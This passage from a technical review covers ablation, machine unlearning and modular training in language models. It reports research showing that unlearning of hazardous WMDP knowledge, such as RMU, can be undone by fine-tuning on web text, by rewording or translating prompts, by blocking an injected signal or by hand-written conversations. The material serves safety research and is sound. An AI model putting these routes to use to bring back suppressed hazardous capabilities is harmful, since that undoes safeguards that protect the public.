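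In the largest model, 34 heads made up most of the backup response, compared with a single head in the model with 1 billion weights. With so many heads responding, some of their changes may cancel out. All these results come from one kind of sentence, so the decline in repair with model size may not hold for other abilities.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation also occurs in a model that processes images. The amount of compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on how much its removal disturbed the network.

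### Abilities that depend on a few heads

Self-repair does not always prevent a small ablation from doing much harm. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, disabled some abilities by ablating just five attention heads. They studied six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. To find the important heads, they switched off random groups of heads in 100 or more runs and used statistics to identify which ones lowered the score when missing.

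Ablating the five heads most important for mathematics lowered accuracy on school word problems by 23 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by at most 1.3 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, two heads accounted for a drop of 35 points. The researchers found similar small sets for writing code, rhyming and swearing.

These heads are necessary for the ability but do not contain all of it. When Bair and colleagues kept only the important heads and switched off most of the others, the models did badly. Earlier work cited in the paper found that one of the two main mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B uses the first number in a sum and the other uses the second. Ablating these heads may therefore keep the numbers from reaching the parts that do the calculation, much as damage to a fibre bundle may have cut off areas that Leborgne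 needed for speech.

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate abilities more, which would fit the weaker repair in Gupta's larger models. But Bair's figures are mixed. On the word problems, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost 23 points, while the 7-billion-weight model lost 61.

Some abilities also seem to lack a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to represent whether something is alive. After removing them, the researchers searched the rest of each model by the same method and found no other small set that could replace them. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

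### How much a single neuron does

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts less often than researchers had long thought. Such mixing is the usual explanation for why neurons are hard to interpret, and it would also mean that deleting the neurons behind one ability damages others. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job.

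In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A neuron can be easy to interpret and still be one of many that support the same fact, so more interpretable neurons don't necessarily make knowledge easier to delete.

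The number of neurons a model needs also seems to grow with its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to predict text almost as well as they do with all their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These figures are for text prediction in general, and a particular ability may depend on far fewer neurons.

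### What a test score means after an ablation

A model can fail a test after an ablation for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Bair and colleagues tested ablated models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced the score to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, and did the same on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge with the same format. The head probably helped the models answer multiple-choice questions, so the ablation may have left the hazardous knowledge intact. In Llama 3.1 8B, no set of heads they tried produced a large drop on WMDP.

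Ablating certain heads in the first layers did even broader damage. With one of these heads ablated, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated a single sentence on the word problems, and on one coding test it kept writing a function that checks for prime numbers, whatever the task. A low mathematics score from such a model is very weak evidence that it has lost mathematical ability in particular.

Tests that require long answers can also exaggerate the damage. If a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete about 60 per cent of its solutions without an error. If an ablation reduces the accuracy of each step to 97 per cent, that figure falls to about 22 per cent, although the model can still do nearly everything it could before.

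The value that replaces a part's output also matters. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 2 for true statements and 6 for false ones. Setting it to 0 may make the model classify every statement as true, because 0 is even further from the value for "false" than 2 is. Setting it to 4, halfway between the two, would remove the distinction without favoring either answer. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a part to zero, to its average or to its value on another text can each shift the signal by a different amount, which the researcher usually doesn't choose.

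A good score can be just as misleading, because the rest of the model may be compensating for the damage. Gupta and colleagues deliberately stored the weights of ten attention heads in Pythia-410M at low precision. The heads' direct contribution to the right answer fell by 1.70 points, but that answer's lead in the model's output fell by only 0.54, so measuring the output alone would have missed more than two-thirds of the loss.

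Disabling the suspected backups together with the original part can expose a loss that the backups would otherwise hide, as it did in GPT-2 Small. To find candidates, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once with the name movers intact and once without them, and looked for heads that mattered more when the name movers were missing. This kind of search finds only parts that can compensate immediately, and further training might still bring the ability back by another route.

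## How retraining brings back what was removed from a model

Further training can restore an ability after an ablation even when self-repair does not. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, call this effect neuroplasticity, a word from brain research. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million weights, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then zeroed the half of its neurons most closely tied to place names and retrained it.

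They scored the model by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's marked names that are correct, and recall is the share of the real names that it finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Before the ablation, F1 was 0.937. Afterwards, precision was 0.019 and recall was 0.147, which gives an F1 of 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised F1 to 0.915, and eight passes raised it to 0.928.

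### Where the place names reappeared

To find the neurons, Lo and colleagues ranked every neuron by how much its average activity on words labelled as place names differed from its average on other words. They repeated the ranking after retraining. The last layer had originally held the largest share of high-ranking neurons, 22 per cent after an adjustment for the number of neurons in each layer. Its share was now 9 per cent, and layer 4 had the largest, 20 per cent. In GPT-2, the high-ranking neurons ended up spread more evenly.

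Once the strongest neurons are gone, weaker ones can rise in such a ranking without changing, as in a winner-takes-all map of the cortex. But at least some neurons did change. One neuron in layer 5 had responded most strongly to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, its top five words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight passes, "Bronze" was back in the top five, so the neuron responded to a mixture of old and new content.

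Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with related content are "primed" to take up a lost concept. This is plausible because training changes weights in small steps, and a neuron that already responds to "Egyptian" needs only a small change to respond to "Damascus". In DistilBERT, the neurons that responded most to place names after retraining tended to be ones that had related content before. But the scatter was wide, and the researchers warn against drawing a definite link. In DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, most neurons kept similar content whether or not they took up place names.

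None of this proves that the retrained model depends on its new place-name neurons. Testing that would require a second ablation, like the one that identified the role of the premotor cortex in recovered monkeys.

### Relearning without a comparison

The retraining used the task's own data, with the place names still labelled. A model could recover on such data by learning the task again, even if the removal had erased everything it knew about place names. The relearning was also not clearly fast. The original training took only three passes, so a model that recovered most of its performance in two needed at most a third less training.

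Retraining taught DistilGPT2 something new. Its F1 started at 0.434, fell to 0.385 after the ablation and reached 0.507 after eight passes of retraining, well above where it began. Zeroing a random half of its neurons did more damage than zeroing the supposed place-name neurons, lowering F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, so the search had evidently not found the neurons that mattered most to the task. In DistilBERT, the ablation was not specific to places, since F1 fell by about 95 per cent for place names and 96 per cent for names of all kinds.

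A researcher could compare the damaged model with a control that has the same neurons zeroed and its surviving weights scrambled. If the damaged model relearned much faster than the control, something useful must have survived, although it might be general knowledge of English. To test for knowledge of place names in particular, the researcher could retrain the damaged model on text without place names, then test it on them. A second control, a model that had never learned to mark places, would get the same retraining and test. If only the damaged model improved, the improvement would have to come from knowledge still in its weights.

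### Unlearning by scrambling a model's activity

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a piece of knowledge or a capability from a model. Developers use it more often than deleting neurons, which they seldom try. It needs forget data, which is text covering what the model should lose, and retain data, which is text covering what it should keep. A simple method trains the model to predict the forget data badly and the retain data well.

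A widely used method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activity inside the model instead. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), together with the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge. It works as follows:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses one layer, and draws a random list of numbers, *u*, which stays the same throughout. A large number *c* multiplies it to give a target.
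2. The model reads forget data, and the training procedure measures how far the activity at the chosen layer is from the target.
3. The model and the frozen copy both read retain data, and the procedure measures how far apart their activity is.
4. The procedure adds the two distances, giving the second a weight *α*, and adjusts the model to reduce the total.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is:

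loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the layer's activity in the model being trained, and h₀ is its activity in the frozen copy. The bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers in h and h₀.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and the target is (6, 8). Before training, the activity on a piece of forget data is (1, 2), so the first term is 25 + 36 = 61. The second term is 0 because training has not yet changed anything. After some training steps, the activity on the forget data is (3, 4), and the first term has fallen to 25. But activity on the retain data has moved from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.2), a squared distance of 0.05. If α is 100, this adds 5, for a total of 30. A high α therefore heavily penalizes disturbing the model's other knowledge.

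In the model Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, and on its computer security questions from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent on both. Overall accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by only one point, but it fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the data the model was trained to forget.

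Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answers from the unlearned model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. The Center for AI Safety went further on its web page about the project, *The WMDP Benchmark*, claiming that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge altogether, whereas ordinary safeguards teach a model to suppress it.

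The loss only rewards scrambled activity on inputs that resemble the forget data, so a model can minimize it while the weights that hold the facts stay mostly unchanged. Probes would miss these facts because they read the scrambled activity.

An informal research note, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, found that much of RMU's effect on Zephyr-7B came from a strong, meaningless signal. The unlearned model added this signal to its own activity partway through its layers when asked hazardous questions, which turned its answers into gibberish. When the researchers blocked the signal, the model wrote coherently again and regained about 71 per cent of its lost score in biology and 45 per cent in computer security. The rest of the loss remained, so RMU had also done something deeper. The researchers guess that it had diverted neurons the model needed for these subjects, but their early checks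 were inconclusive.

*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that the scrambling can also start when an otherwise harmless question contains a single word from the data the model was trained to forget.

Other methods lower a WMDP score without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes one that redirects a model's activity while it runs. Accuracy on the computer security questions fell from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent, and general knowledge hardly changed. Everything the model had learned was still in its weights, so a score near chance can't show that knowledge is gone. Researchers still rely on such scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which proposes a rival to RMU, measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP. *K-Bench* (2026) points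 out that evaluations of methods that change the weights usually assume that answers to test questions reveal any remaining knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949, and a model trained and then unlearned there in the same way. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In symbols:

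I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much unlearned information remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger used retraining to estimate it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining could not have taught the model the tested facts, so any that came back had probably remained in the weights after unlearning. Hinton and Plaut used the same logic when they retrained a network on some of its random associations and tested it on the others.

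The researchers tested three unlearning methods, which were RMU, training on wrong answers, and the simple method that makes a model worse at the forget data. They defined the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method when unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge.

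The recovery rate of 88 per cent somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that knew nothing would still get some questions right by guessing. Suppose the original model gets 65 per cent of four-choice questions right. Guessing would get 25 per cent right, which is a recovery rate of 25/65, or 38 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 57 per cent. That is about 80 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge still came back.

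In one test, the researchers applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain data fell to 25 per cent, yet retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

Deeb and Roger could compare an unlearned model with one that had never known the facts only if the facts were invented, so they made up random names and birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy on some of them after retraining on the others, so the facts were independent. They then taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and tried to remove them. After RMU, retraining brought most of the birthdays back. After either of the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, so accuracy was at most a few points above that of the model that had never known them. These two methods may have removed most of the information. Knowledge added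 by fine-tuning may be shallower and easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, in which case tests on invented facts make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

The researchers also checked that retraining can reveal knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to stop giving the answers. The first half was unchanged, so it must still have contained the facts. Accuracy was 35 per cent after unlearning and 83 per cent after retraining on other birthdays.

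Failure to recover the facts would be weaker evidence that they were removed, because retraining on some might not reveal the others if a method hid each fact differently. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because the parts of a skill give clues to one another.

### Text that does not contain the answers

Retraining can restore knowledge even when the new text includes none of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts that left out every sentence naming Hermione Granger. Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after retraining. In another experiment, the researchers retrained on general public information related to hazardous topics that did not contain the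 answers to the test questions. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and in one case the average grade rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after retraining.

A simpler experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how this works. They trained a model on strings of first names in which "Anthony Mark" often occurred as a pair, then made it unlearn them. Retraining on text that stopped at "Anthony" also made "Mark" more likely to follow, although "Mark" never appeared in that text. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them. The pair returned more often when that link was stronger. When the pair had occurred seven times in each string, the retrained model produced it in every test. With three occurrences it did so in 23 per cent of tests, and with one occurrence it never did.

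The kind of text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, a list of women's names did so in 20 per cent of tests, and gibberish in 9 per cent. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish, so sharing the key word was not enough. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that shared sentence structure does more to bring forgotten content back than shared topics, which researchers have overemphasized. It reports that varying the structure of the forget data makes unlearning faster and recovery less likely.

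Even fine-tuning on unrelated text can be enough to bring back hazardous knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied two methods to two models: RMU, and LLMU, which trains a model to predict the forget data badly. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary web text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, in per cent. The third column of figures is the best result from rewording or translating the questions, or from putting other answered questions before them.

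| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | Best with changed prompts | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 72.0 |

Brief training on general web pages is very unlikely to teach a model this much specialised biology, so most of the answers must have survived unlearning. This is much better evidence of survival than the recovery Lo found, because Lo retrained the model on the task's own data.

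After unlearning, the models scored below the 25 per cent that guessing would give because they often gave no valid answer. When the Llama model treated with LLMU did answer, it was right 59 per cent of the time. It may have answered only the easier questions, but it had clearly lost less knowledge than its score of 3 per cent suggests. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning teaches a model to filter out harmful questions. If the filter is a single general habit, almost any ordinary training might weaken it, which could explain why retraining on unrelated text worked here but did little in the experiment with names.

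### Why the changes are easy to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general explanation. They divided a model's activity on forget data into directions, each a fixed pattern across many units, and ranked them by how much the activity varies along each. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many different texts share them. Unlearning mostly changed activity along these directions, and retraining reversed most of that change, often more than 90 per cent of it.

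In a simplified model of training, they derive how much of the change along a direction retraining undoes:

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−b × v × T)

Here v is the variation along the direction, T is the amount of retraining and b is a constant. If b × T is 1, a direction with v = 4 recovers by 98 per cent and one with v = 0.1 by only 10 per cent. Retraining on almost any text affects the shared directions, so this recovery resembles the effect Hinton and Plaut found, in which relearning some items restores others when their inputs overlap.

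Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method, minor component unlearning (MCU), that leaves the dominant directions out of the loss. They combined it with an earlier method, CIR, which removes similar shared directions from each weight update. They added both to MLP Breaking, a form of unlearning that makes the output of MLP blocks on forget data unlike the original output. The table shows WMDP accuracy in per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, before and after retraining on part of the forgotten material.

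| Method | Security, unlearned | Security, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The original model scored 57.6 in security and 64.0 in biology. With both CIR and MCU added, the biology score stayed close to chance even after retraining, and the general knowledge score fell by less than a point. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU alone reduced RMU's security score after retraining only from 54.6 to 53.9.

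These are the best results among the methods described here, but they don't show that the knowledge was removed. By the formula above, ten times as much retraining would raise the recovery of the slow direction from 10 to 63 per cent. The researchers argue that recovery along minor directions would stay incomplete even then, because the corrections from different examples tend to cancel out, but this argument depends on the same simplified model. They did not test whether cleverly worded prompts, or storing the weights at lower precision, would bring the knowledge back.

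### Planting knowledge at known places

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights hold a given fact, so nobody can check whether unlearning changed the right ones. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which those weights are known. They continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the weights in most of the model's layers. When the model trained on text about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. Three groups then served as forget data, which unlearning should remove, and three as retain data, which it should leave intact.

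The researchers scored each weight by how it had changed during unlearning. They measured precision as the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set scored higher than one from outside it. A perfect method would get 1, and a method that ignored location would get 0.5. They tried three leading methods on the smaller model's email addresses. The most precise, SimNPO, got only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which try to locate knowledge before editing it, were no more precise.

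For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues restricted a basic unlearning method to the weights at the true locations. It scored 0.915, suppressed the email addresses slightly better than SimNPO, and did less harm to the model's general abilities. They then trained all the unlearned models on details of other invented people and repeatedly prompted them for the unlearned details. The model edited only at the true locations leaked the fewest email addresses, while those edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many.

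Accurate targeting can make removal last longer, but it may not be essential. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant to retraining as the method that was given the locations. The planted facts are also unusual, because ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a fixed 5 per cent of the weights. The researchers acknowledge that knowledge in normal models may be too spread out to locate, and suggest confining sensitive material to known parts of the model during training.

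### When suppression may be enough

Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not always require removal. If a developer keeps the weights private and lets people only send prompts, outsiders cannot retrain the model unless the developer also offers fine-tuning. Li and colleagues designed their main tests of RMU for users who can send prompts and see outputs but cannot see the model's internal activity. In a reply to the note on RMU's shallow effects, a member of the team said the paper had mostly considered companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Such a company can apply unlearning again after the customer has finished. The team member also welcomed tests against people with more access, and a later reply said the original paper had acknowledged this weakness.

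Suppression by RMU held up fairly well against the changed prompts that Doshi and Stickland tried. The treated models' biology scores on WMDP rose, but only to 21 and 29 per cent, close to what guessing would give. LLMU was less reliable, with a score of 37 per cent in one model. Developers can also add separate filters on what users ask, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a simple defence even for a model that has relearned. But it is hard to establish that suppression will hold, because testers can't try every prompt. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people got past RMU with hand-written conversations that automated tests had not found.

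Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer reapply unlearning or require a filter. Unlearning with RMU then gives little protection, since ordinary fine-tuning can undo it even when the user isn't trying to. Newer methods such as MCU may make the capability harder to recover. Other developers try to avoid the problem earlier, by filtering the training data or by training the model so that a capability is concentrated in a part they can later delete.

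## Building a model so that a capability can be cut out

A mixture-of-experts model seldom keeps all its knowledge of a subject in one expert, so deleting a single expert usually won't remove the subject. Researchers have therefore tried to create removable parts through training.

### Why deleting an expert seldom deletes a subject

For each token, the router gives every expert in a layer a weight, and only the k experts with the highest weights run. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, write the layer's output as:

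y = Σ G(x)ᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the activity that reaches the layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is that expert's weight. Suppose a layer has four experts with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and k is 2, so the output is 0.4 × E₁ + 0.3 × E₂. If an engineer deletes the first expert, the router picks the second and third, and the output becomes 0.3 × E₂ + 0.2 × E₃. How much the model loses depends on what the first expert could do that the third can't.

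Wang and colleagues sorted the questions of the general knowledge test MMLU into nine fields, such as law and physics, and listed the k most heavily used experts for each field. They compared each pair of lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.87 in all three models they tested. Two lists of eight that share seven experts would score only 7/9, or 0.78, so most fields used nearly the same experts. These shared experts seemed to handle grammar and the structure of an argument, while less-used experts supplied knowledge of particular fields. The overlap may be somewhat exaggerated, because they normally recorded the routing at the last token of each question, where multiple-choice questions on any subject look much alike.

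*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues the opposite, that experts specialize in narrow tasks. Some of these tasks are mechanical, such as joining the pieces of a word, but a few experts come close to covering a subject. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, responds to legal and patent citations.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile the two views by looking at single neurons inside the experts. They gave six models text on medicine, mathematics, code and other material, and picked out the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that contributed most to each kind of text. The neurons picked out for two samples of the same kind overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples of different kinds. So neurons specialise by subject, but the experts that contain them serve several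 subjects. In the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, about 35 of the 256 experts in a layer held more than their share of the neurons specific to a typical kind of text. Deleting all 35 would remove 83 per cent of those neurons, along with many that the model needs for other things.

The sets also varied with the format of the text. For the same subject, the sets for multiple-choice questions and for free text overlapped by only about 35 per cent. This is another reason to distrust a low multiple-choice score after a deletion.

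Experiments that delete experts are consistent with this picture. OLMoE runs eight experts per layer for each token. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that removing the seven with the highest weights, in one layer at a time, typically lowered the probability of the right next token by less than 2 per cent. In the last layer, however, the right token became at least fourteen times less likely in the worst 5 per cent of cases. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), removing one expert that a model had selected for a concept, such as religion, did not reliably harm the model's handling of that concept more than removing a comparable expert did. The paper suggests that the model may compensate for the missing expert.

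Single facts sometimes depend on a few experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes a search for the experts behind individual facts in GLM-4.5-Air. Switching off the experts found for each question left the model unable to answer it in any language in 69 of 381 cases (18 per cent). Switching off experts found for a different question did only slightly more damage than switching off random ones, so the search had found experts specific to the question. But facts that the model knew in most languages were markedly harder to disable, and developers are likely to care most about such well-learned knowledge.

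### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A developer can also keep a capability out of a model by never training on the relevant text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They drew up a list of terms common in texts on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data. A weaker filter used a trained classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

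The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The filtered models knew little about dangerous biology, and they resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best unlearned models withstood. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent on the biology questions of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model.

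Filtering depends on good labels, which are expensive for billions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when O'Brien's classifier is set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, 56 per cent of the documents it flags are harmless. A looser filter would keep more useful text, but any hazardous text it missed would train the whole model. A developer who also wants a version with the hazardous knowledge, perhaps for vaccine researchers, has to train a second model.

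### Choosing which weights a text can change

In ordinary training, each example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead let the developer decide which examples may change which parts of the network. In its simplest form, the change that an example makes to a weight is:

change = −η × m × g

The gradient, g, measures how the error on this example would change if the weight rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. The mask, m, is 1 if the example may change this weight and 0 if not. If every m is 1, this is ordinary training. The masks affect only the corrections, so the whole network can still process each example.

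Cloud and colleagues masked corrections as they passed backwards through the network, which also changed the corrections that reached earlier weights. Shilov and colleagues instead calculated all the corrections first, then discarded the forbidden ones. They found that this method, which they call selective gradient masking, did less harm to the rest of the model and let less of the unwanted subject into it.

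The developer reserves a small share of the attention heads and MLP units in every layer as the removable part. If the unwanted subject is biology, the rules are:

| Training text | Removable part while the model runs | Can change the removable part | Can change the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Yes | No |
| Labelled as something else | Off | No | Yes |
| Not confidently labelled | On | Yes | Yes |

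After training, the developer deletes the removable part by setting its weights to zero. The rule for text on other subjects prepares the model for this deletion by training the rest of the network to work without that part.

### Where the unlabelled examples go

The advantage over filtering is that related biology nobody has labelled may also end up in the part of the model that can be cut out. Cloud's group saw a hint of this effect, which they call absorption, when they trained a model of 303 million weights on web text. In the middle layers, they let corrections from the word "California" pass only through a single number in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied the rule only to "California".

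A likely explanation is that early specialisation reinforces itself. Suppose labelled articles have trained the removable part to recognise cell biology, and the model then trains on an unlabelled article about cells. The removable units respond strongly, and training changes a weight more when more activity passes through it, so most of the correction goes to their weights. These units also already predict part of the text correctly, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

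Shilov and colleagues found part of this pattern in a model of 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Unlabelled Spanish produced much larger corrections than English in the removable weights, but corrections of similar size in the remaining weights. Very little Spanish ended up in the remaining weights, so the researchers suspect that the direction of the corrections also matters.

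To measure how much did, they compared the model, after deletion, with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, 144 million tokens of it could change any weight. The model had learned as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was:

965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.007

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With masking, leakage fell steadily as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights. These models are tiny, but Boglioni and colleagues used the same kind of masking to plant personal details in a model with 7 billion weights and saw little change in its general abilities.

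### Relearning biology after four kinds of removal

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled whole articles, so plenty of biology remained in articles labelled as something else. In each layer, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units.

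The researchers compared masking to two filters. The weak filter removed articles on biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activity on unwanted text, to an ordinary model. Then they retrained all four models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each predicted biology as well as the ordinary model.

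Savings are the share of the original learning effort that relearning does not need. The model with the strict filter needed 92 million tokens, and it is the best available stand-in for a model that never learned biology, so savings are 1 − (tokens needed to relearn / 92 million).

| Removal method | Biology tokens needed | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 86% |
| Weak filtering | 85 million | 8% |
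| Strict filtering | 92 million | 0% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 0% |

By this measure, RMU left most of the biology in place, while masking left nothing that made relearning faster.

The figure of exactly zero savings for masking depends on which filtered model is used for comparison. The strictly filtered model had also missed medicine and chemistry, which probably made biology harder to learn. Compared with the weakly filtered model, the savings would be −8 per cent, meaning that relearning took slightly longer than learning from nothing. This might only be because masking had damaged the model in general. To check, Shilov and colleagues retrained the filtered models from earlier points in their training, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. The masked model then regained biology faster than the weakly filtered one at first, before the two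 converged. Some of its biology was evidently easy to recover, which a single figure for savings does not show.

Masking also made the model worse on general topics, where it did as well as an ordinary model would with 5 or 6 per cent less computing power. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the equivalent loss was 38 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the weak filter and 67 per cent for the strict one. Both filters slightly improved general knowledge, because the researchers used the time saved for other articles.

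The masked model was poor at biology even before the deletion, performing about as well as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less computing power. The removable part was probably too small or too isolated to learn the subject properly, so much of the biology missing after the deletion had never been learned. With a larger removable part and looser masks, the loss before deletion fell from 85 to 30 per cent, but the loss after deletion also fell, from 99 to 88 per cent. A developer who wants a version that is good at biology for some users therefore has to accept a less thorough removal for the others.

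### A separate module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP block. During training, the labels on the data determine which module is active, so the modules don't need a router as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model do. After training, the developer switches modules on or off for each group of users. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

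The separation is looser than in selective gradient masking. In the main experiment, text on a sensitive subject always changed that subject's module and had a 50 per cent chance of changing the shared part too. Some general text also passed through a randomly chosen module, to train the shared part to work with or without a module.

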